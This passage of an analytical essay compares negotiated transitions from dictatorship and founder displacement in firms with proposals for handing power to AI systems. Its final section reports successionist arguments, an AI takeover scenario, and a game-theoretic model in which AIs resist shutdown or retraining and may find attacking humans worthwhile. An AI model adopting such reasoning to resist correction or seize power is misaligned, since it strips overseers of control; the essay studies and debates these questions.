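Not all of the negotiated transitions were peaceful. Hardly anyone died in Poland's, and few died in Chile's, though secret police agents murdered a Chilean opposition leader in September 1989. In Spain, political violence killed between 500 and 600 people from 1975 to the early 1980s, most of them victims of the Basque separatist group ETA. In South Africa, about 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and the election of April 1994, more than twice as many as in the previous five years. Many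 died in fighting between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist party that members of the security forces secretly helped.

Relative to population, about seven times as many people were killed in South Africa's negotiated transition as in Romania's revolution. South Africa's transfer was violent if any transfer that involves killing counts as violent. It may still have prevented a far bloodier civil war, but nobody can know how many people such a war would have killed.

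### What outgoing elites kept

Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) examined 122 transitions to democracy since 1800. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy began under a constitution that the dictatorship had written. Fearon and Francois's *Elite-Initiated Democratization* used a different list of regimes, covering 1946 to 2004, and found the same in 37 of 77 cases (48%).

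Democracies amended or replaced 50 of these 80 constitutions. Another eight democracies fell back into dictatorship before changing theirs, and the remaining 22 constitutions were still in their original form in 2006. Democracies changed their constitutions about two and a half times as fast once the former dictator had died. Recessions also made change more likely, but only after his death. Albertus and Menaldo explain that old elites rally around particular people and posts, so they find it harder to organise when those are gone.

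Dictators fared better after leaving office when the new democracy kept a constitution written by their regime. Of the last dictators before democracy, 17% suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, and such punishment was about 25% less likely under an inherited constitution. Dictators whose constitutions survived also lived longer after leaving office. Albertus and Menaldo put this difference at about 5%, but the coefficient they print implies roughly two-thirds. Ministers from these regimes often prospered too, and several of Pinochet's joined the boards of banks and large companies.

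But an inherited constitution is a poor measure of a negotiated exit. Romania counts as having inherited its constitution because the communist one stayed in force until 1991, even though rebels had shot Ceaușescu, the leader it was supposed to protect. South Africa is not among the 122 cases because the definition of democracy requires a ruling party to have lost power, and the ANC had not.

Selection is also a problem, because a regime strong enough to impose a constitution may be strong enough to protect its members without one. In their 2014 article, Albertus and Menaldo use the strength of the state and the legislature under the dictatorship as instrumental variables for the constitution. This helps only if neither protects ex-dictators except through the constitution. That is doubtful, because a strong state has police and judges who may remain loyal to them.

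Protection for the outgoing regime came with less redistribution. Democracies that inherited their constitutions had total government spending 1.8 percentage points of GDP lower, and social spending 0.5 points lower, than democracies that wrote their own. Amending an inherited constitution was associated with a 3.8-point rise in social spending. That rise is far larger than the original 0.5-point gap, so the amendments can hardly explain all of it. A shift to the left among voters could have led to both the amendments and the spending.

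In Chile, inequality was higher ten years after Pinochet left the presidency than when he left. It had also risen while he ruled, so his constitution may have preserved an existing trend or failed to reverse it.

Agreement among elites can also benefit ordinary citizens. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) presents statistical evidence that inclusive agreements among political elites improve liberal democracy (rights and limits on government) in a constitution's early years. Albertus and Menaldo themselves find that democracies with inherited constitutions score well on checks and balances, and a rule that stops a new majority from taxing the rich may also stop it from jailing its critics.

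### Does the first defeat make the next one easier?

If rulers fear defeat because they cannot know what will follow, the first government to lose an election and survive unharmed should reassure later ones. Przeworski tested this with about 3,000 elections since 1788. On average, countries needed nine elections to reach their first peaceful change of party, 3.4 more to reach the second, and another 2.3 to reach the third. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful change of party through an election.

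*The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski, 2021) reprints his 2015 figures on how often periods of regular elections ended in a coup or another constitutional breakdown.

| Peaceful changes of party so far | Periods | Broke down before the next change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 | 51% |
| 1 | 156 | 26 | 17% |
| 2 | 102 | 13 | 13% |
| 3 | 72 | 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 10% |
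| 5 | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| More than 6 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

Part of the drop after the first change arises because countries waited much longer for the first change than for the second, and so had more time to break down. The rest could reflect habit or the dropping out of fragile countries.

For example, suppose 100 sturdy countries each have a 5% risk of breakdown before each change of party, and 100 fragile ones each have a 50% risk. The average risk starts at 27.5%. After five changes, about 77 sturdy countries and three fragile ones remain, and the average risk has fallen to about 7%, even though no country's own risk has changed.

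When Przeworski controls for income and for how long elections have been running, each past change still lowers the risk of breakdown, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the margin of error reaches zero. Income strongly predicts breakdown in the same data. Some habit effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the table suggests.

Close elections offer a better test, because chance largely decides whether the government wins or loses. *Electoral Turnovers* compares such elections across countries and finds that replacing the government improves several measures of national performance. Better prior conditions are therefore less likely to explain both turnover and success, but the finding does not show that one loser's concession leads the next loser to concede.

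Recent refusals to accept defeat show the limits of any habit of leaving office peacefully. By 2020 the party in power in the United States had lost a presidential election and left peacefully 22 times, and Przeworski's model put the chance of a breakdown at around one in a billion. Donald Trump then refused to concede, and his supporters stormed Congress. Democracy survived, so the model did not strictly fail, but a few hundred breakdowns are too few for any model to justify a figure that small. In Brazil, supporters of the defeated president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in January 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

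Przeworski suspects that polarisation can make parties fear defeat as they did at the first election, however often power has changed hands. In a model he built with two colleagues, losers resist when the difference between winning and losing outweighs the harm they would suffer in a fight. A ruling party can also accept its first defeat peacefully. Botswana's lost in 2024 for the first time in 58 years, and the president conceded before officials had finished counting.

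In Myanmar, the army broke a bargain that guaranteed its own power. Its 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of parliament and three ministries for the armed forces. According to Fearon and Francois, the elected government could pass laws but could not carry them out in areas the army controlled. After its party lost badly for a second time in November 2020, the army alleged fraud, and nobody could stop it from seizing power the following February.

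### How guarantees decay

A promise of safety has to last for the rest of the recipient's life. If a guarantee has a 2% chance of failing each year, it has a 67% chance of lasting twenty years. At 3% a year, the chance is 54%. An officer of 45 should therefore value the same amnesty less than a dictator of 75 would.

Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998. That October, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, who wanted to try him for torture and other crimes. Britain sent him home in 2000 after finding him unfit for trial, and he died in 2006 with cases pending and no conviction. Chilean negotiators had not broken any promise to him, but their guarantees could not bind Spain or Britain, which had made none.

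His arrest weakened the bargain at home as well. Chilean judges increasingly held that an unsolved disappearance was a kidnapping still in progress, which the amnesty of 1978 could not cover. Courts later convicted hundreds of former agents, and the head of the secret police died in 2015 while serving sentences totaling more than 500 years. In 2005 parliament abolished appointed Senate seats and allowed the president to dismiss military commanders. The voting system lasted until 2015, so the politicians and businessmen around Pinochet kept their protection longer than the men who had done the killing.

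Argentina's generals had less to bargain with, because they left power in 1983 after losing a war with Britain. The new Congress annulled the amnesty they had granted themselves, and in 1985 a court convicted five junta members. After officers mutinied in 1987, Congress shielded most of the lower ranks from trial, and a later president pardoned the leaders. During the 1990s the army lost money, men and the ability to frighten governments, so it could no longer enforce these guarantees. Congress annulled the protective laws in 2003, the Supreme Court struck them down two years later, and courts have since convicted more than 1,000 people.

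### Honouring the bargain or prosecuting

The main argument for honouring these bargains is that rulers still in power may refuse to leave if they see earlier bargains broken. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years. When foreign governments urged Muammar Gaddafi of Libya to step down in 2011, he could see that Taylor's asylum had not lasted. Albertus and Menaldo think a deal would have been better for Gaddafi and for the 30,000 casualties of the civil war, but that he was not irrational to refuse one. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric has found that before 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as others to go into exile, and that afterwards they were much less likely to do so.

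Those who favour prosecution reply that the negotiators gave away other people's claim to justice. The families of the disappeared in Chile never agreed to the amnesty, which the regime had granted itself. Supporters of prosecution also argue that impunity encourages further abuses. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink found in 2010 that new democracies that held human rights trials later had less repression than those that did not, although governments that hold trials may already have firmer control of their armies.

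Each argument fits some promises better than others. Reserved seats and protected jobs mostly take money and influence from the public, and the negotiators had some right to offer them. But immunity for torture takes a claim away from the victim, and many states have signed a treaty that requires them to prosecute torturers. The argument from deterrence weakens with time. Breaking a promise in its first year could restart the war it ended. A trial thirty years later mainly affects what rulers elsewhere believe, though Krcmaric's finding suggests that this effect is real.

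South Africa's sunset clause set how long officials would be protected, and its amnesty required confession. The amnesty bargain depended on prosecuting people who did not confess, but prosecutors brought very few such cases. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a judicial inquiry into whether earlier governments had deliberately blocked these prosecutions.

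## How founders lose control of their firms

Chile's amnesty shrank as the army lost the power to defend it. A founder who loses control of her firm depends much less on anyone's power or goodwill, because courts enforce the contracts that cover her shares and her departure. She also loses control through contracts, by signing it away in stages in return for money.

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses its chief executive, and at first the founder may be the only director. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young firms, usually want board seats as well. Ewens and Malenko, in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (2025), explain that an investor's other rights may be enough to block a sale of the firm, but only the board can start one. The replacement of a founder as chief executive, whether by choice or under pressure, is called founder displacement. It can happen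 against her will once she no longer controls most of the board seats.

### An invented firm over three rounds

Suppose a founder holds all 6 million shares in a new firm. In the first round of funding, an investor pays $2 million for 2 million new shares, and the founder and an ally fill two of the three board seats. In the second round, another investor pays $8 million for 2 million more shares. The board grows to five: the founder, her ally, two investors and an independent director whom both sides accept. In the third round, a fund pays $40 million for 2.5 million shares and demands the ally's seat.

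| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm afterwards | $8m | $40m | $200m |
| Founder's share of the firm | 75% | 60% | 48% |
| Value of the founder's shares | $6m | $24m | $96m |
| Seats: founder's side | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Seats: investors | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seats: independent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After the second funding round, the founder owns most of the firm but can lose her job by three votes to two if the independent director sides with the investors. She cannot use her shares to replace the directors, because a shareholder agreement reserves certain board seats for particular investors. After the third round, the investors can dismiss her on their own, although her shares are worth sixteen times as much as they were after the first round.

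Ewens and Malenko found a similar sequence in 7,780 start-ups between 2002 and 2017. Founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards at the first financing. At the second, independent directors held the deciding vote on 36% of boards. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards. Start-ups were more likely to have a tie-breaking independent director when an early investor had often replaced chief executives at other firms. Ewens and Malenko see these directors as mediators who protect executives and investors from each other.

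Founders have been giving up control more slowly. After the second funding round, investors controlled 60% of boards at firms that first raised money in 2003, compared with about 25% at firms that first raised money in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute the change to founders' stronger bargaining position as more investors competed to fund them. Their best evidence comes from 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power and some start-ups no longer had to buy expensive hardware. Investor control then became less common in the industries that benefited most than in others.

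Dual-class shares let a founder sell most of her firm without losing control. Suppose her shares carry ten votes each, all others carry one, and a majority of votes elects the whole board. After three rounds she has 60 million of the 66.5 million votes, or 90%. If her shares lose their extra votes when she sells them, she can keep selling until she owns little more than 9% of the firm and still outvote everyone else combined. Founders usually get such shares shortly before a firm lists on a stock exchange, when agreements reserving board seats for investors typically end. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of the shares.

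Extra votes give limited protection to a founder whose firm is running out of money. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork in September 2019, when its plan to list its shares collapsed. The firm needed cash, its largest investor wanted him gone, and he resigned as chief executive. At the genetic-testing company 23andMe, all the independent directors resigned in 2024 after a dispute with Anne Wojcicki, the co-founder, who had about 49% of the votes and wanted to buy the company. She resigned as chief executive when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a non-profit she controls bought most of the business a few months later. Daniel Ek faced no such pressure at Spotify, where he and his co-founder held most of the votes. He chose when to hand over to two colleagues, and became executive chairman in January 2026.

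### How success puts founders at risk

The business scholar Noam Wasserman collected data on thousands of start-ups. In his lecture *When Founders are Replaced* (2012), he reported that half the founders had lost the chief executive's job by the time their firms were a little over four years old, and that 52% had lost it by the third round of funding. The board initiated 73% of replacements.

*Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) followed 202 internet firms and found that a founder's risk of being replaced as CEO rose sharply when the firm finished developing its product, and again each time it raised money. Founders celebrate both events, and a founder who has just succeeded is especially unwilling to hear that she should go. One reason the risk rises is that the job changes, and a founder who is good at building a product may never have run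 a sales force or a finance department. The other is that each funding round gives investors more board seats.

These two explanations are hard to separate in firms with venture capital, because the investors who fund growth also get board seats. Chen and Thompson (2012), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish firms, almost none of which had such investors. Each firm had a single founder, who counted as replaced only if they stopped running the firm but kept ownership of it. In general, nobody could have forced these founders out. Replacement was still most common among the firms with the lowest and the highest sales, and least common around the 25th percentile. Growth therefore seems to make founders unsuited to the job even where no investor can dismiss them. Some founders of the firms with the lowest sales may have left for better-paid work.

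A founder's expertise may offer some protection. In a study of several industries, Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found that founders were more likely to keep the job when the top managers had more specialised technical knowledge.

### Control or wealth

Wasserman describes founders as choosing between being rich and being king. In an interview with Voyles (*The Hypergrowth Conundrum*, 2013), he said that founders are likely to regret raising large sums from outsiders if they want control, or refusing to share control if they want wealth.

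Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested this trade-off with data on 6,130 American start-ups. He distinguished two levels of control, a board majority and the chief executive's post. Each level a founder kept was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, and the gap was larger in firms at least three years old. If the two differences compound, a firm whose founder kept both was worth 31% to 39% less than one whose founder had given up both.

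A lower valuation doesn't necessarily make the founder poorer, because she may own more of the firm. A 45% stake in a firm worth $65 million is worth almost as much as a 30% stake in one worth $100 million. It is also unclear whether founder control lowers a firm's value or low value leaves the founder in control. Investors compete for promising firms and take seats on their boards, while the founder of an unpromising firm keeps control because nobody offers to buy a stake. Wasserman partly addresses this by comparing the same firms at different times in some cases, but a firm's prospects can improve just before investors arrive.

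Lew Cirne experienced both sides of the trade-off between control and value. He founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of its five board seats within two years. The board then replaced him with a professional chief executive, who sold the firm for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. He founded his next company, New Relic, alone, funded it himself for as long as he could, and kept control of the board. Wasserman wrote that Cirne made these choices even at the expense of value. Yet New Relic went public with Cirne still in charge, and investors bought it for $6.5 billion in 2023, two years after he had stepped down as chief executive.

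### Do firms do better without their founders?

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) covers 11,929 venture-backed firms founded between 1995 and 2008. Only 15% of them replaced a founder in an executive post during the period. Wasserman's figure of 52% is much higher partly because it covers only firms that reached a third round of financing, which leaves out those that failed earlier with the founder still in charge.

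In a simple comparison from the *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"*, one set of results shows that firms that replaced a founder were about 6 percentage points less likely to list on the stock exchange or find an attractive buyer. This suggests that replacement does harm, but the difference may also reflect which firms replace their founders. Boards may act mainly when a firm is already in trouble, and good managers may refuse to join a failing firm.

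To get round this selection effect, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join or start a rival firm. Between 1995 and 2016, 14 American states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. Boards replaced fewer founders where stricter enforcement left fewer experienced executives free to move, and more founders where enforcement became looser. The legal changes served as an instrument, like the sex of an owner's first child, because they affected the supply of successors without depending on how any particular start-up was doing.

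In the same set of results, the estimated effect of replacing a founder changes from negative to positive when the instrument is used. Replacement raised the probability of a listing or attractive sale by 42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 73 points. The estimated value of the firm at exit was about five times as high, but the interval ran from a 9% gain to a 26-fold increase. The evidence that replacement helped is therefore fairly good, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

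The result also depends on non-compete laws having no other important effect on start-ups, but they also affect whether a firm can hire engineers and keep its own. Ewens and Marx found no significant link between the legal changes and the total number of listings and acquisitions in a state. This is only mildly reassuring, because the estimate is consistent with anything from 31% fewer to 27% more of them when enforcement tightened. The benefit applies to firms that replaced a founder because a good outsider was available. A board that dismisses a founder with no replacement in mind may do much worse.

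CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) reports that start-ups were more likely to replace their chief executives when prominent investors helped fund them. The successors were disproportionately outsiders who had already run a start-up, and the companies performed better after they arrived.

Ewens and Marx also looked at whether replaced founders stayed in another role, and write that "replacement appears to help more when replaced founders leave the startup". A founder who stays may keep the loyalty of the staff and undermine the new chief executive, much as retired presidents restrain their successors. But the legal changes affected who lost the job, not who stayed on afterwards. Of the 1,322 replaced founders whose careers Ewens and Marx could trace, 38% stayed. Those who stayed were more likely to have a doctorate (19% against 12%) and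 less likely to have a business degree. Firms that kept the founder may have depended on a scientist and been harder to sell for that reason.

The Danish results are less favourable to replacing founders. Among firms whose founder gave up the job by 2002, only 35% survived under the same ownership until 2004, compared with 74% of the rest. Among the survivors, firms that had replaced their founder had sales 55% higher than those that had not, although both groups had started at a similar size.

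The gap in survival is exaggerated, because Chen and Thompson left out firms that closed or changed hands by 2002 with the founder still in charge, but kept those that did so after replacing him. Without the early exits in both groups, the survival rates are 53% for firms that replaced their founder and 74% for those that didn't. If closed or sold firms count as having no sales, average sales in 2004 were 2.7 million kroner for firms that replaced their founder and 3.6 million for the others. Leaving out the early exits raises the first figure to 4.1 million, which makes replacement look beneficial overall. Chen and Thompson reran their survival analysis without most of the early exits and still found more failures after replacement, except among firms with middling initial sales, where the difference was no longer statistically significant.

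Newer research uses founders' premature deaths, which have little to do with how their firms were doing. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, Danny Kim and Minjae Kim compared thousands of start-ups that lost a founder in this way with nearly identical firms that did not. The firms that lost a founder were about 50% less likely to change afterwards, especially in recessions. Danny Kim advises investors not to treat dismissing a founder as "an automatic lever". This is consistent with Ewens and Marx's findings, because a death removes the founder without providing a successor, whereas the boards in that study had usually found an experienced one. A firm can lose something when its founder leaves and still gain overall if the new manager is good enough.

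### When a relative takes over

Owners who keep control can choose a successor from their own family. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) examined 5,334 changes of chief executive in Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. A relative took over in 39% of cases where the departing chief executive's first child was a son and 29.4% where it was a daughter. The paper uses the first child's sex as an instrument and estimates that appointing a relative lowered the firm's operating return on assets by at least four percentage points. The drop was largest in large firms, fast-growing industries and industries with highly skilled workers.

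One doubt is that the child's sex also affects how well the family has trained its heirs, as Domnisoru and Miller found in Finland. Bennedsen and colleagues found no significant differences in profitability, firm size or number of children between firms with first-born sons and firms with first-born daughters at the time of the handover. When they used the deaths of chief executives as a second instrument, they also found that family successors hurt profitability.

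Kingdoms that let the eldest son inherit even when he was untalented may have had fewer civil wars as a result. A family firm that follows the same rule gets little of that benefit, because a dispute over who runs a firm is unlikely to lead to war.

### Apple in 1985 and OpenAI in 2023

A board's vote removes a founder only if the people the firm depends on accept it. Steve Jobs, who co-founded Apple, helped recruit John Sculley as its chief executive in 1983. In 1985, after disappointing sales of the Macintosh computer, the board allowed Sculley to remove Jobs as head of the Macintosh division. Jobs planned to oust Sculley during Sculley's trip to China, but a colleague warned Sculley, and the senior executives took Sculley's side. Jobs had only about 11% of the shares and too few allies to threaten the company. He remained chairman with nothing to run, then resigned that September.

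OpenAI's board had even stronger formal powers in November 2023. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, lost the chairmanship and resigned.

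By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive. Only one of the four directors kept his seat.

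OpenAI's directors had legal authority over the firm, but all of its staff might soon have left. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could go together without losing their income. They also had a financial reason to support Altman, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Their letter is therefore an unreliable measure of personal loyalty.

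Later disclosures suggest that the directors prepared their case against Altman more carefully than they planned for the days after his dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

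Research on other start-ups gives boards good reason to worry about losing staff. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which also used premature deaths, found that losing a founder significantly increased staff turnover, especially in older and larger start-ups. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) found that the death of even one employee who had joined in a firm's first year reduced employment and revenue for at least ten years. A founder who leaves alive could do more damage than these results suggest, because he can hire the people who follow him out.

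Wasserman's figures show that boards often succeed in removing founders. But the figures count only replacements, so they don't show how often a board tried and failed, or decided not to try because it feared losing the staff. Jobs later benefited when Apple came to need him. The company was losing huge sums when it bought his new company, NeXT, and brought him back as an adviser. In 1997 the board dismissed the chief executive, and Jobs demanded that most of the directors resign, which they did although he had no formal power to make them.

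### Why these conflicts stay bloodless

A founder and her board are both subject to a state that has far more force than either of them and enforces the contracts they signed, while a ruler and his heir have no such protection from each other. If a dismissed founder refuses to leave the building, the police can remove her. If the directors try to take her shares without paying, she can sue.

A specialised business court in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, can quickly decide who lawfully holds a board seat or an office. Investors pressed Travis Kalanick to resign as chief executive of Uber in June 2017. Two months later the venture firm Benchmark sued him over his right to fill three board seats. It dropped the case in January 2018 after a new investment changed the balance of power on the board, and Kalanick sold part of his stake for more than $1 billion.

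A founder also has much more to lose by wrecking the firm than by leaving it. The founder in the invented example would still own shares worth $96 million the day after her dismissal. A public fight that reduced the firm's value by 30% would cost her almost $29 million. The investors together would lose even more, so they have a reason to pay for a quiet exit. At WeWork, SoftBank, the largest investor, offered Neumann a package worth up to $1.7 billion, most of it for his shares. SoftBank later withdrew its offer for the shares. Neumann sued and settled for roughly half of what he would have received for them.

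Severance contracts can therefore work as lasting exit guarantees, but they do not protect a founder from every loss. A board dominated by investors sold the software company Trados for $60 million and left the ordinary shareholders with nothing. Ewens and Malenko cite the case as an example of conflict between investors and other shareholders. In 2013 the Delaware court criticised the directors' conduct but held that the price was fair, because the ordinary shares had been worthless before the sale.

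Founders can also start again, which deposed kings usually can't. Jobs took several Apple employees with him to NeXT, and Apple sued him but soon settled. Neumann raised $350 million for a new property company in 2022. In January 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab parted with Barret Zoph, a co-founder, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him. Most founders have more modest prospects. In Denmark, founders who had left firms with higher sales later earned somewhat more than those who had left firms with lower sales, but they were no more likely to start another business.

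A board's vote has much less force where outside enforcement is weak or slow. In June 2020 the directors of Arm China, a chip-design joint venture, voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. He had not founded the company, but he held its official seal, which Chinese companies need to sign documents, and remained its registered legal representative. He stayed in charge for almost two years, until the authorities in Shenzhen registered his replacements. In Russia in the 1990s, courts could not reliably protect ownership, and dozens of people died in the struggle to control the aluminium industry.

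## Succession institutions proposed for AI systems

Kings, presidents and founders passed power to other people. Several writers compare these successions to a possible transfer of power from humanity to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it creates. They draw opposite lessons, and some propose institutions much like those that dynasties, parties and boards have tried.

### Who compares AI with a successor

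Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued for welcoming AI successors in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said succession is inevitable because no organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that people can choose whether to see these beings as their offspring or as strangers. His claim that the most intelligent beings will gain power is the most doubtful, since primogeniture kept mediocre kings on their thrones for centuries while abler ministers served them.

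In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, hopes for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He regards permanent human rule as a fantasy, but he does not think that just any powerful AI would deserve to take over.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, compares humanity to the eighteenth-century aristocracy. In an online comment, he argues that aristocrats could have tried to block the industrial revolution to preserve their power, but that many gained from it as individuals. He thinks advanced AIs may deserve control over the future just as human children do, so a peaceful and gradual loss of human power need not be bad. However, how well his comparison holds depends on the country. English landowners mostly kept their estates, while many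 French nobles lost their land in the 1790s and some were executed.

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the economist James Miller warns about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by pairing thirteen ways it could go wrong with precedents in which a similar pattern did serious harm. He argues that smarter and better organised newcomers typically rebuild their surroundings to suit themselves, and that the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the change. Miller later agreed with a reader that he should have included successful defences. Without them, his cases show that such disasters can happen but not how often.

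Critics call the views of Sutton and Faggella successionism. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that such ideas spread because they relieve the discomfort of building a technology that might destroy its makers. This could explain their appeal, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A more direct objection is that nobody can define what makes life valuable well enough to have a machine pursue it. For example, if complexity is what matters, the best possible universe is random noise. A defender can reply that someone might prefer a wise and kind AI to any biological descendant without wanting to maximise anything.

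Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument for giving decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions, because they would be less likely than people to make terrible moral errors. It responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously.

### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

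Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026). In a decision-handoff, AI systems in effect make the important choices, even if a human formally approves them. In a trust-handoff, AI systems become able to betray people, and people rely on them not to do so.

His example of a decision-handoff is a child king with a trusted grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier is the better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war. The descendants of al-Nasir Muhammad who reigned in Egypt while Mamluk commanders governed were in a similar position. Roman emperors, by contrast, made their own decisions but had handed trust to the Praetorian Guard, which could kill them at any time.

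People can come to trust AI systems long before letting them make decisions. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, an AI that guards its own network and designs its successor is in a position to take over by September 2027. For months afterwards, executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders, and the AI obeys them.

Even an AI that would never betray anyone might be a poor choice to run things. Kokotajlo compares it to a candidate for chief executive who is honest and would leave if the board asked, but who has a different attitude to risk and would lead the organisation in a direction the board did not want. He expects the people in charge of AI to trust AI systems too early and delegate decisions to them too late. The systems could then have enough power to take over while people still insisted on making decisions that the systems would make better.

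A reader objected that the idea of trust-handoff is hard to define. If all employees acted together, they could seize their employers' property, yet nobody says that shareholders have handed trust to the working class. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight exists and whether power lies with one AI or many competing ones. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and asked for better terms. The reader's questions help distinguish the emperor's position from the shareholders', because an emperor faced one guard under a single command, while shareholders face millions of people with different interests.

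Cleo Nardo, in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (August 2026), assumes that people have handed over both trust and decisions, and argues that the AIs might give decisions back. Nardo suggests four possible reasons:

- The AIs conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it.
- They achieve a limited aim, such as ending an immediate danger, and leave the next phase to people.
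- They could go further only by becoming more capable, and cannot make sure that they would still be trustworthy.
- They discover that their own values are wrong but are honest enough to step aside.

The last of these is the least reassuring, because it requires an AI with bad values to behave well on the point that matters most. Nardo concludes that people should keep their decision-making institutions in place during a handoff.

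A handback would resemble the end of a regency, as when Henry III of England took over government from the men who had ruled for him as a child. But Henry was growing up, whereas a reader of Nardo's essay argues that people would lose ability under a handoff. Their judgement would decay because they would review the AIs' proposals without having to devise and carry out plans themselves. If the AIs did well, nobody would notice the loss, and maintaining human skills would look like a waste of money. The reader therefore thinks that people would have to keep practising, although how they would do so is an open question.

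### Legal rights as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that giving AIs some legal rights would make people safer. They consider AIs that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and are powerful enough to be hard to control but not powerful enough to be sure of winning a war.

Current law treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AI works partly for its own ends, its owner will want to replace or retrain it, and the AI can pursue those ends only by preventing that. This conflict can be modeled as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AIs, and AIs attack by permanently disempowering humans. In the payoff table, the AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

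| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects the assumptions that attacking is better than defending and that war destroys wealth. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

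A bare right against deletion might not help either. Suppose humans respect this right but still make the AIs work mostly for them, which gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so there is peace. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, which is too little to give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. All the losses from the right also fall on humans, who would be tempted to withdraw it later, so the commitment problem remains.

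Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to fight would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to punish it. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

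This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, discounting the future can make peace impossible, though they write that in general it would only mean more bargains were needed. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. Peace requires a discount of no more than 0.06% per bargain, which is about 20% a year with daily bargains but only about 3% with weekly ones. An AI that traded weekly and saw a 5% chance each year that a new government would cancel its rights would do better to attack. Larger or more frequent bargains would make peace easier to sustain.

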